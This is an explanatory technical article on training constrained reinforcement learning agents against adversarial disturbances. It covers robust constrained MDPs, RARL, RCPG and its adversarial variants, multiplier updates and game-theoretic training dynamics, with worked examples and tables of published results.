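# Training constrained reinforcement learning agents against adversarial disturbances and action perturbations

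## What does it mean to train a constrained agent against an adversary?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep a cost, which represents harm or wear, within a limit. Engineers usually train such agents in a simulator, where falls and collisions cause no real damage. Adversarial training adds a second learner to the simulator, the adversary, which learns to disturb the agent in the most damaging ways it can, so that the agent encounters bad conditions before deployment.

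Suppose a four-legged robot earns reward for walking at a commanded speed and incurs cost whenever a joint turns too fast. In the simulator, it walks well and keeps its cost under the limit. When somebody shoves it, it recovers by swinging two legs hard and walks on, collecting nearly all of its reward but ending the run over its cost limit. Nobody pushed the robot during training, so it had no chance to learn a gentler recovery.

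A real machine can exceed its limit even when nothing pushes it. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, then ran them five times on the real car and ten times on the real quadruped. Policies from a standard training method stayed within the limit in simulation but went far beyond it on both machines. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) found the same failure in simulation. They trained agents that met their limits on ten tasks, then changed the physics, and the agents exceeded the limits by more as the change grew. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes such violations to differences between the training environment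 and the one the agent is deployed in.

### The constrained problem

At each time step t the agent observes a state s_t (for the robot, its joint angles, velocities and tilt) and picks an action a_t (its motor commands). A transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and it may involve chance. Every step yields a reward r(s, a). Later rewards count for less: the reward at step t carries the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The expected discounted sum is the return:

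J_r(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

These ingredients make up a Markov decision process (MDP). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has a cost c(s, a) as well, whose expected discounted sum J_c(π) takes the same form, and a cost budget d. The agent's problem is then to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book and notes that the best policy may have to randomize. For example, suppose a cautious policy has zero reward and zero cost, while a bold one has a reward of 100 and a cost of twice the budget. Choosing between them with a fair coin before each episode gives an average reward of 50 and an average cost exactly equal to the budget. Always using the cautious policy would yield no reward, and always using the bold one would exceed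 the budget.

Most algorithms handle the constraint by putting a price on cost. They form the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and look for the policy that maximizes it and the Lagrange multiplier λ that minimizes it. While λ stays fixed, the term λd does not depend on the policy, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. The multiplier then moves according to how far the cost lies from the budget, with a step size α:

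λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

If the budget is 10, the measured cost is 14 and the step size is 0.05, λ rises by 0.2. If it rises from 1.0 to 1.2, for example, each unit of cost now cancels 1.2 units of reward. When the cost falls below the budget, λ decreases.

This mechanism responds only to costs that occur in training. In experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues on a simulated two-legged walker, two agents that were not trained to make the constraint robust satisfied it in the unaltered simulator. Their multipliers quickly dropped to zero, as if satisfying the constraint required no loss of reward. The same agents violated the constraint on walkers with different thigh lengths.

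A budget on expected cost also limits only the average across episodes. Ignoring discounting, a budget of one collision per episode permits a policy that has no collisions in ninety-nine episodes and a hundred in the next. For some machines, a single violation is too many. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where exceeding the torque limit once can ruin the hardware. A stepwise constraint, written h(x) ≥ 0, requires every visited state x to be safe; h might be the distance to the nearest car minus a safety margin. In theory, setting the budget to zero achieves the same thing, since a cost that is never negative averages zero only if violations have probability zero. But a learning algorithm estimates that average from a finite number of episodes, which may not include a rare violation. To guarantee a stepwise constraint under disturbances, the agent has to remain in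 a robust invariant set, the states from which some policy can stay safe forever despite the disturbances.

### Choosing a transition model

The CMDP takes the transition model P as given. A robust MDP replaces it with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of transition models that might be the true one, and judges each policy by the worst of them:

maximize over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of J_r(π, P)

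Such a set usually surrounds a nominal model, the best available estimate. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) lets the next-state probabilities for each state and action deviate from the estimate by a bounded total amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times that state and action appear in the data.

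The shape of the set affects how hard the problem is to solve. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that for an arbitrary set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which in practice makes large problems intractable. The standard remedy is to assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. This assumption makes the problem tractable but also pessimistic, because real errors are often linked. For example, a robot that is heavier than expected is heavier in every state.

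The same problem has a second description, as a game. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game the agent picks an action a, an adversary picks an action ā, and both determine the next state through P(s′ | s, a, ā). Whatever reward the agent gains, the adversary loses. Now fix the adversary's policy ν. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP, whose transition model is the average over what the adversary might do:

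P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ā ν(ā | s) P(s′ | s, a, ā)

Suppose a walking robot slips with probability 0.1 when nothing pushes it and 0.5 when something does. If the adversary pushes half of the time, the agent faces a transition model in which the robot slips with probability 0.3. Another adversary policy gives another transition model, and the models from all the policies open to the adversary form an uncertainty set. Training against an adversary is therefore a search through transition models for a bad one. Conversely, an uncertainty set can be treated as an adversary. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) describes the set as the adversary's set of actions, and Bossens builds an adversary of this kind, a network that takes a state and an action and outputs the next-state distribution.

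One difference is that the adversary in a robust MDP commits to a single transition model, whereas in a game it can react to what has happened so far. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this distinction does not change the best worst-case return when returns are discounted and the set of models is convex, closed and rectangular. Outside those conditions it can. In an adaptation of one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1, and the set contains only two models, which differ in which door that is. If the adversary must commit, the agent guesses once, sees the result, and chooses correctly from then on, for a return of about 4.29 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the adversary may swap the doors between visits, the agent can only keep guessing, and its return falls to about 2.37. A wrong mass in the simulator resembles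 the committed adversary, and an agent with memory can adapt to it. Gusts and shoves are closer to the adversary that swaps the doors.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) argues that uncertainty sets around a nominal model cannot represent opponents who respond to the agent, such as drivers who block an aggressive merge and close the gap on a hesitant one. This claim is too strong, because the worst model in a robust MDP also depends on the agent's policy. But the example does show that limiting the adversary to models close to a nominal one may be the wrong way to describe what other drivers can do.

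Adding the cost gives the robust constrained MDP (RCMDP). As Mankowitz and colleagues define it, the agent maximizes its lowest return over the uncertainty set while keeping its highest cost over that set at or below d. The lowest return and the highest cost may come from different transition models.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), gave the game its present form in deep reinforcement learning, but without a cost function or constraint. It started from an idea in H∞ control, the part of control theory that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. The idea is that an error in a model acts like an additional force. Too much friction under a foot, for instance, acts as a force against the direction of motion. An engineer who cannot list every way the world may differ from the simulator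 can therefore let an adversary apply forces and train the agent to withstand them.

The agent's and adversary's policies are neural networks with random initial weights, and they train in turns. For a set number of updates, the adversary's network stays frozen while the agent runs episodes against it and improves by trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move a policy. Then the agent's network stays frozen while the adversary trains on the same kind of episode with the sign of the reward reversed. Pinto and colleagues kept training the adversary because an agent that faces a fixed opponent can overfit to it. They capped the force the adversary could apply because a strong enough adversary can always make the agent fail, while training against one with no strength is the same as ordinary training.

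The experiments used five standard simulated bodies, with 50 agents trained on each from different random starts. The table gives the reward of the best agent of each kind in tests without disturbance.

| Body | Where the adversary pushes | Best agent, TRPO alone | Best agent, RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
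| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2D | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The best agents scored higher with RARL on two of the five tasks. But the average over all 50 agents was higher with RARL on every task except the pendulum, where the methods tied, so part of the benefit was that fewer training runs went badly.

The tests under changed conditions measure robustness more directly. Pinto and colleagues froze the finished agents and trained a new adversary against each. The agents trained with an adversary performed better, as one would expect, since the test resembled their training. The researchers then changed the mass of the pendulum, or of the torso on the cheetah, hopper and walker, and separately the friction of the ground, neither of which an adversary had varied in training. The RARL agents kept more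 of their reward, and on the hopper and cheetah they did so for most combinations of mass and friction. This result supported the idea that training against adversarial forces also helps agents handle errors in physical parameters, at least for these bodies.

The paper matters more as history than as a current benchmark. Several later studies ran into a problem summarized in *Taming the Adversary* (2026): the adversary can learn faster than the agent, produce overly aggressive disturbances and destabilize training. The alternating scheme is still in use. For example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) replaces TRPO with a newer optimizer but otherwise keeps the two phases.

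### Why robust reward does not protect the budget

RARL uses a reward adversary, which looks for the policy ν that minimizes the return J_r(π, ν) of a given agent policy π, without regard to the cost J_c. Keeping the agent's return above some level against every permitted disturbance therefore does not bound its cost.

A delivery robot might earn reward for speed and incur cost for coming close to pedestrians. An adversary could slow the robot without changing its path, or push it sideways into a crowd without slowing it. An adversary trained to minimize reward learns to slow the robot, because the sideways push doesn't lower reward, and the agent becomes good at resisting being slowed. Giving the agent a Lagrange multiplier does not fix this, because the multiplier only penalizes costs that arise during training, when the adversary never pushes the robot sideways.

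Mankowitz and colleagues measured the effect of making the reward and the constraint robust, using agents that trained on the worst of three altered simulators per task and were tested on nine or ten others. All the agents had a constraint in their objective, and overshoot is the amount by which average cost exceeded its limit. With one base algorithm, making only the reward robust raised the average return from 673 to 708 and left overshoot almost unchanged, at 0.17 against 0.18. With a second algorithm, the return rose from 599 to 686 and overshoot stayed at 0.19. Making the constraint robust as well cut overshoot to 0.10 in both cases. These agents faced a short list of simulators instead of a learned adversary, so the figures are indirect evidence about RARL, but RARL also lacks a robust constraint.

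In some tasks, earning reward and staying safe overlap. If falling over both ends the reward and causes the damage, an agent that learns not to fall in order to keep earning reward also protects its cost budget. But designers usually add a separate cost because maximizing reward is not always safe, and the adversary then needs an objective that includes that cost.

### Where a disturbance can enter

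*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) survey the forms that the adversary's power has taken. Four of them change what happens in the world:

- An external force pushes on chosen points of the body, as in RARL.
- A physical parameter such as mass, friction or limb length takes another value, either for a whole episode or suddenly in the middle of one.
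- The transition probabilities themselves change, as with Bossens's adversary, without any physical story about the cause.
- The agent's action changes on its way to the motors. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) the agent chooses a and the world receives a + δ, where the adversary picks δ; in other versions, known as action-robust MDPs, the adversary sometimes takes over the action completely.

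Attacks on observations are a separate problem. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that they make the agent act on false information. When the dynamics are disturbed instead, the agent sees the true state, but the disturbance worsens the outcome after it chooses an action.

All four forms can be expressed as a choice of transition model, but they do not allow the same set of models. In RARL's pendulum task, for example, the agent can push the cart only along a line, while the adversary can push the pendulum in two dimensions, an effect that no corruption of the agent's own action could reproduce. The disturbance bounds also measure different things, and there is no simple conversion between a limit on force in newtons and a limit on how far probabilities can shift. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify both what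 the adversary can act on and the bound on its disturbance.

### Drawing disturbances at random

The usual alternative to an adversary is domain randomization, the method whose policies failed on the car and the quadruped of As and colleagues. Before each episode the simulator draws its settings ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, from a fixed distribution. For a CMDP, As and colleagues write the problem as

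maximize E_ξ[J_r(π, ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] ≤ d.

Nobody picks the settings to do harm, and many simulators can run in parallel, which keeps training fast and explains much of the method's popularity. Its weakness under a constraint is that the second expectation averages cost over the settings. Suppose the budget is 10 and the policy incurs a cost of 5 in nine equally likely settings and 50 in the tenth. The average is 9.5, so training accepts the policy, but if the real robot resembles the tenth setting, its cost will be five times the budget. An adversary that can choose the setting and is rewarded for raising the cost would find the tenth one and keep the agent there until its behaviour changed.

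Judging agents by the worst case makes them cautious. On the walker with altered thighs, the agents that Mankowitz and colleagues trained for a robust constraint ended well below their cost limit, which the researchers took as a sign of an overly conservative solution. Simulators also only approximate the physics, which As and colleagues name as a second reason why cost in simulation can understate the real cost. Adversarial training helps less with this problem, because the adversary can choose only among disturbances that the simulator can produce.

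## Should the adversary attack the reward, the cost or both?

The adversary in RARL minimizes reward, and an agent that trains against it can still exceed its cost budget. The natural repair is to change the adversary's objective. Suppose the agent's policy π is fixed, and ν stands for any adversary policy that the disturbance bound permits. Then:

- A reward adversary chooses ν to minimize J_r(π, ν).
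- A cost adversary chooses ν to maximize J_c(π, ν).
- A Lagrangian adversary chooses ν to minimize J_r(π, ν) − λJ_c(π, ν).

The Lagrangian adversary's objective is the agent's Lagrangian without the constant λd, so at any fixed λ the two play a zero-sum game. The multiplier λ determines how heavily the adversary weighs cost against reward. At λ = 0, it is the reward adversary. When λ is very large, a unit of cost outweighs any reward, and it acts as a cost adversary. At intermediate values, it will help the agent earn more reward if doing so raises the cost enough.

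### Two routes and two winds

Suppose a delivery drone can take route A or route B, and the adversary chooses a headwind or a sidewind. The sidewind speeds the drone up but pushes it towards buildings. The cost budget is 2. The last two columns show the quantity that a Lagrangian adversary minimizes, for a low and a high Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

| Route | Wind | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost at λ = 0.5 | Reward − λ × cost at λ = 3 |
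|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | headwind | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 3 |
| A | sidewind | 9 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| B | headwind | 4 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| B | sidewind | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2 |

A reward adversary sends a headwind on both routes. Route A then earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 1, and route B earns 4 at a cost of 0.5. Both costs are within the budget of 2, so the agent takes A for its higher reward. In a sidewind, A has a cost of 4, which is twice the budget. The adversary never sends a sidewind in training, though, because the agent would earn more than it does in a headwind.

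A cost adversary applies a sidewind on both routes. This exposes the violation on A, so the agent correctly takes B. But B earns 5 in a sidewind and only 4 in a headwind, so training overstates B's guaranteed reward by 1. This error is harmless while B is the only safe route. If there were also a route C that earned 4.5 at a cost of 1 in either wind, the agent would still choose B, even though C guarantees more reward, because it would never have trained on B in a headwind.

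Against route A, a Lagrangian adversary compares 6 − λ in a headwind with 9 − 4λ in a sidewind. The sidewind gives the lower number only when λ exceeds 1. Against route B, the switch comes at λ = 2. When λ is below 1, the Lagrangian adversary chooses the headwind on A, as the reward adversary does, and misses the violation. This problem can persist because the headwind cost on A is 1, which is under the budget, so the usual update lowers λ further.

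Even at a good value of λ, the merged attack is weaker than the one in the definition of an RCMDP, which takes the lowest reward and the highest cost separately. For route B these are 4 and 1, although no single wind produces both. At λ = 2 they give B a value of 4 − 2 × 1 = 2, but the Lagrangian adversary has to pick one wind and can only lower the value to 3. Ganguly and colleagues note more generally that the worst attack on the reward need not be the worst attack on the constraint, which can leave a gap between the Lagrangian solution and the best policy that meets the budget.

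*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains two adversary networks, one against safety and one against performance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses one adversary, which minimizes a joint value that caps the task value with a safety value and contains no multiplier.

### The robust constrained policy gradient

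Robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), the first algorithm for RCMDPs, trains against an adversary that attacks either the reward or the cost, but not both. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, began with two worst-case transition models, one for the task objective and one for the constraint cost. But an episode runs under a single model and produces both the reward and the cost. They therefore proposed choosing one of the two models, depending on whether robustness matters more for the task or the constraint, and measuring both reward and cost under it.

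This adversary is calculated rather than trained. For each state and action, it may replace the nominal distribution over next states with any distribution within an L1 distance α (the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities). To find the worst one, the algorithm sorts the possible next states by estimated value and moves probability from the best states to the worst. It can move up to α/2, because each unit moved counts twice in the L1 distance.

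For example, suppose three next states have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and estimated values 10, 2.1 and 2.0. With α = 0.4, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the first state to the third, which makes the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

RCPG runs each episode by sampling next states from these worst-case distributions. It then works backwards through the episode to add up the discounted task cost and constraint cost, and adjusts the policy to lower their weighted sum. It also updates λ in the usual way, but in smaller steps.

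Russel and colleagues tested RCPG only on inventory management, a standard problem in which an agent orders stock to meet random demand. The agent trained with neither robustness nor a constraint had a slightly higher expected return than the two robust agents. Of those two, the constrained agent had the higher return. Their plot shows returns but not constraint costs, so it gives no evidence that the constrained agent stayed within its budget.

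A later version, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021), came close to the Lagrangian adversary. Its theory takes the worst case of a value function for the reward minus λ times the cost, but its algorithm still selects worst-case transitions by the value of the reward alone.

### Three criticisms and a partial repair

One of Bossens's three objections to robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG) is that the adversary attacks only the reward or only the cost, although the agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost.

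RCPG also trains the agent against the worst case from the first episode, which may make the task too hard for an untrained agent to learn anything useful. In a maze where most moves fail, for instance, the agent may never reach the goal and so never learn that it exists.

The remaining objection is that the sorted list is sensitive to small changes in the value estimates. In the example above, the second and third states have almost equal values. If the estimate for the second drops from 2.1 to 1.9, the adversary moves its entire 0.2 to that state instead of to the third, and the probabilities jump from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The same state may also become the worst outcome for every other state and action, so one wrong estimate early in training can change the whole environment between one update and the next.

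Bossens's simpler remedy, RCPG with Robust Lagrangian, keeps the same procedure but sorts next states by estimated reward value minus λ times estimated cost value. The adversary then attacks the Lagrangian, which answers the objection about the objective, but the sudden start and sudden jumps remain.

### Adversarial RCPG

To deal with all three objections, Bossens replaced the calculation with a neural network that acts as the transition model and learns along with the agent. Training in Adversarial RCPG goes as follows:

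1. Fit the adversary's network to the nominal model, so that the agent starts in an ordinary environment.
2. Run an episode in which the agent picks each action and the adversary's network supplies each next state.
3. Update the agent to raise reward minus λ times cost, and update λ as usual.
4. Update the adversary to lower the same quantity, with a penalty for straying too far from the nominal model.
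5. Return to step 2.

The environment therefore gets harder gradually, and a change in the estimate for one state moves the adversary by one small step instead of replacing its distributions.

The penalty in step 4 enforces the disturbance bound, which requires the adversary's distribution to lie within an L1 distance α(s, a) of the nominal one for every state and action. A second multiplier, λ_adv, sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding this bound, just as λ does for the agent's budget. Using a single λ_adv for all states and actions keeps the method manageable when there are many of them.

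If the penalty applied only to the states that occur in the episode, the adversary could reduce it by steering the agent towards states where the adversary's distributions are close to nominal, while leaving those in other states far outside the limit. Bossens prevents this by computing the penalty's gradient on a fresh random batch of states and actions. The update to λ_adv still uses the episode. According to Bossens, the adversary kept to the limit in practice, but a penalty, unlike a hard restriction, can't guarantee this throughout training.

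The size of the limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of random samples is likely to lie from its true value. With S states, A actions and n(s, a) recorded visits to a state and action, the radius is

α(s, a) = √( (2 / n(s, a)) · ln(2^S · S · A / δ) )

With this radius, the uncertainty set contains the true transition model with probability at least 1 − δ. Bossens used δ = 0.1. In a 5-by-5 grid, a move can end in at most five cells, so 2^5 replaces 2^S. With four actions, the radius is about 0.46 after 100 visits, which lets the adversary redirect up to 23 percent of the probability. After 400 visits, the radius is about 0.23 and the adversary can redirect up to 11 percent.

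Two theorems justify the updates. Write Q_L(s, a) for the expected future reward minus λ times the expected future cost after taking action a in state s, and V_L(s) for its average over the agent's actions. For an agent with parameters θ,

∇_θ V_L(s_0) ∝ E[ Q_L(s_t, a_t) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Moving the parameters along the gradient of log π_θ makes an action more likely. The formula weights that gradient by how good the action turned out to be. The formula is the standard policy gradient theorem, which applies because reward and cost have the same discount factor, so r − λc can serve as an ordinary reward.

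For an adversary ν with parameters φ, the counterpart is

∇_φ V_L(s_0) = Σ_t E[ V_L(s_{t+1}) ∇_φ log ν_φ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ]

The adversary's "action" is the next state, and the adversary updates against this gradient, so next states that are good for the agent become less likely. The proof relies on the adversary affecting only where the agent goes next, not the agent's policy or the reward for a given state and action. (The derivation drops the discount factor, which would give each term the weight γ^(t+1).) Each theorem gives the correct update direction for one player when the other is fixed, but neither shows that the agent and adversary reach a stable outcome when both keep updating.

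### Comparing the adversaries

Bossens's experiments compare the three objectives most directly, because they use the same algorithm for each. A random policy first gathered data for the nominal model. Each method then trained for 5,000 episodes, with 20 separate runs, and each trained agent ran 50 times in every altered environment.

In the inventory task, the agent buys items at 2.49 and sells them at 3.99. The constraint limits how many items it may order at once, and the budget allows it to exceed that limit by about one item every ten steps. The tests use nine combinations of the mean and spread of demand.

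In both navigation tasks, the agent has to get from one corner of a 5-by-5 grid to the opposite one. In Safe Navigation 1, six grey cells each carry a cost of 1, and the budget is 3. Test 1A changes the probability that a move succeeds, and test 1B adds random displacements at a growing number of states and actions. In Safe Navigation 2, seven grey cells each carry a cost of 0.1, four red cells each carry a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.4. Test 2A again changes the success probability. In test 2B, half of all moves fail, and each failure sends the agent in a direction the experimenter picked as the most harmful.

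The score is the penalized return, which is the total reward minus 500 times any cost above the budget, and higher is better. The table gives the average score, with the paper's error estimate after the ± sign.

| Method | Inventory | Navigation 1A | Navigation 1B | Navigation 2A | Navigation 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial RCPG (learned Lagrangian adversary) | −3,059 ± 1,342 | −77 ± 20 | −72 ± 19 | −48 ± 10 | −1,437 ± 107 |
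| RCPG, Lagrangian adversary | 32 ± 26 | −191 ± 9 | −274 ± 82 | −317 ± 282 | −1,451 ± 222 |
| RCPG, reward adversary | −3,843 ± 1,568 | −4,826 ± 4,538 | −4,751 ± 3,966 | −276 ± 224 | −1,825 ± 392 |
| RCPG, cost adversary | −7,812 ± 2,148 | −200 ± 0 | −735 ± 312 | −31 ± 8 | −1,259 ± 101 |
| Constraint but no adversary | −3,977 ± 1,244 | −134 ± 20 | −124 ± 19 | −259 ± 218 | −1,682 ± 421 |
| No constraint and no adversary | −28,092 ± 913 | −9,444 ± 6,307 | −8,686 ± 5,718 | −512 ± 299 | −2,396 ± 547 |

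The three RCPG rows differ only in the adversary's objective. The Lagrangian adversary does best of the three in the inventory task and in both tests of Safe Navigation 1, and the cost adversary does best in both tests of Safe Navigation 2. The reward adversary is never the best. In Safe Navigation 1 its average is thousands below zero, which means large violations in at least some runs, the same failure as in the two-route example.

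Bossens argues that the cost adversary succeeds in Safe Navigation 2 because the agent eventually finds the goal but has difficulty staying within so small a budget, so training against attacks on cost helps more. But its lead over Adversarial RCPG is modest, at 17 points in test 2A and 178 in test 2B, each less than 1.5 times the combined error.

No method did well in test 2B. The best score, −1,259, implies that cost exceeded the budget by more than two units, when the budget itself was less than one. The training data came from 10,000 episodes on a grid in which every move succeeded, which gave radii between 0.03 and 0.085. A grid in which half of all moves go wrong is at an L1 distance of about 1 from that model, more than ten times the largest radius, so the test disturbance was far outside anything the adversary could have produced in training.

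How the adversary learns mattered as much as its objective. In Safe Navigation 1, the agent with a constraint and no adversary scored −134 and −124, better than every version of RCPG, none of which found a path to the goal. RCPG with the cost adversary scored exactly −200 in test 1A, which is what an agent would get if it lost one point on each of the 200 steps and never arrived. Adversarial RCPG, by contrast, reached the goal and kept within its budget even under severe disturbances, and its training curves were much smoother. RCPG with a Lagrangian adversary has the same objective as Adversarial RCPG but failed, which is good evidence for the objections about timing and sudden jumps.

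The inventory task gave the opposite result. The simpler Lagrangian variant scored 32, the only positive score in the table, and Adversarial RCPG scored −3,059. At 500 points a unit, that is about six units of cost over the budget. Adversarial RCPG still came second, and Bossens correctly notes that it ranks in the top two in every test, but here it broke the constraint, and its lead over the agent with no adversary is well within the error. RCPG's training also oscillated in this task, but Bossens suggests that this did little damage because any stock level can follow any other and demand on one day does not depend on the day before, so an agent that sees too much of one state still learns about the rest.

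Setting the penalty to 500 also affects the ranking. This is the largest value λ could take in training, and it penalizes a small violation more than complete failure at the task. An agent that avoids every grey cell and never reaches the goal scores −200, while one that reaches the goal immediately but exceeds the budget by a single unit scores about −500. A designer who was less concerned about small violations would rank some of these methods differently.

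### From small tables to continuous states

A grid with 25 states is small enough for a researcher to inspect every transition and change one part of an algorithm at a time, which is how Bossens could separate the adversary's objective from its way of learning. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the method would work on a robot. The Hoeffding radius depends on counting visits to each state, and a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state. Dividing the angles into bins doesn't help much, because with 10,000 bins and four actions, a radius of 0.5 would require about 56,000 visits to every combination of bin and action, unless the designer already knew which few bins could follow each combination.

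Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extended the Lagrangian adversary to continuous states. Their adversary adjusts a few parameters of a Gaussian transition model instead of outputting a probability for every next state. The algorithm clips these parameters to fixed bounds after each update, so the disturbance bound always holds. The agent and the adversary both learn by mirror descent, which penalizes each update for moving too far from the previous solution.

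The tests used cartpole, where a cart balances a pole and must keep its average speed low, and inventory tasks with one and three kinds of stock. On cartpole, after 200,000 training steps, the constrained agent's average penalized return was nearly the same with the adversary (37.3) as without it (36.1). But the adversary is meant to improve the worst case, and it raised the lowest score in any test environment from −17.8 to 12.3.

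On the inventory tasks, the adversary made the average worse after 400,000 steps. With one kind of stock, the average was −933 with the adversary and −838 without it. With three kinds, it was −2,198 with the adversary and −1,139 without it. Bossens and Nitanda also ran a version with an augmented multiplier, which adds the current violation to the weight on cost. In that version, agents trained with and without the adversary both averaged −838 with one kind of stock, and the adversary improved the average from −1,146 to −928 with three. The adversary's objective was the same in both versions, so whether the adversary helped depended on how the algorithm set λ.

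## How are the agent, the adversary and the multiplier trained together?

The adversary's objective depends on λ, and λ depends on costs that the adversary helps to cause. The agent, the adversary and the multiplier therefore have to solve a single problem:

min_{λ ≥ 0} max_π min_ν [ J_r(π, ν) − λ(J_c(π, ν) − d) ]

For a given policy and multiplier λ, the adversary finds the most harmful disturbance within its bound. The agent picks the policy that does best under its own worst disturbance, and λ is set to minimize the agent's best result. An exact solution would complete the adversary's search before each change to the policy, and the agent's search before each change to λ. That would take too many simulated episodes, so algorithms update all three in small steps.

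### The training loop

```
start with agent π, adversary ν, critics Q_r and Q_c, and λ ≥ 0
repeat until training ends:
    1. run episodes in which π acts and ν disturbs
    2. fit Q_r to the rewards and Q_c to the costs
    3. K times: move ν by a step η_ν towards lower J_r − λJ_c,
       then bring it back within the disturbance bound
    4. move π by a step η_π towards higher J_r − λJ_c
    5. run π against ν again and measure J_c
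    6. λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))
```

The critics are networks that estimate how much reward or cost will follow an action. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever the multiplier λ changed.

The adversary has to be present in step 5, because only costs that arise in training change λ. The order of steps 3 and 4 also affects the cost measured in step 5. In the loop above, the algorithm measures the new policy's cost against an adversary that has adapted to the old policy. Bossens and Nitanda update the agent first and the adversary second, so λ responds to an attack aimed at the current policy.

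The step sizes determine which component adapts to which. A large K or η_ν lets the adversary nearly finish adapting to the agent's current policy before the agent updates, but requires more simulation. Convergence proofs for ordinary CMDPs have relied on updating λ more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

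### Why gradient steps can cycle

Suppose one player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and another chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the updates are

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

Each round of simultaneous steps multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the players are 1.6 times as far away after 100 rounds. If the second player waits for the new x before moving, the pair circles the equilibrium without approaching it or moving steadily away, so taking turns is not enough to make the players converge. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) describes alternating steps as behaving markedly differently from simultaneous ones.

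Competitive gradient descent has each player allow for the move that the other is about to make. The two players' steps form the equilibrium of a small local game, built from the gradients and from the effect of each player's move on the other's gradient. For the product xy, the updates become

x ← (x − ηy) / (1 + η²) and y ← (y + ηx) / (1 + η²),

which divide the squared distance by 1 + η² instead of multiplying it. *Competitive Mirror Descent* (2020) extends the method to players whose choices must stay inside a constraint set.

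*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gehring and colleagues, 2021) applies this extension to an agent and an adversary. The adversary can either learn a fixed distribution over physical parameters or react to the state at every step, as in RARL. In each round, the algorithm samples episodes and estimates both players' gradients. It also estimates the interaction between the players by multiplying each episode's total cost by both players' log-probability gradients. It then solves the local game and moves both players to its equilibrium.

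The mirror step can enforce some constraints directly because of their shape. For the rest, Yu and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier and give it to the opposing player, who gains by raising it whenever the constrained player violates the constraint. By the same principle, since the budget in the three-player problem constrains the agent, λ plays against the agent, on the adversary's side.

The test problem was a double integrator, a linear system with a position and a velocity. The agent's control changes the velocity, while the adversary's disturbance pushes on both. The agent and the adversary each learn a linear rule, u = Kx and w = Lx, and the constraint LᵀR_wL ≺ Q keeps the adversary's rule weak enough for an equilibrium to exist. With Q the identity matrix and R_w = 20, the disturbance can be at most about 22 percent as large as the state. At step sizes above 10⁻⁵, ordinary projected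 gradient steps diverged, and so did a version that updated one player in an inner loop. The competitive method remained stable at step sizes up to 10⁻³ and converged faster.
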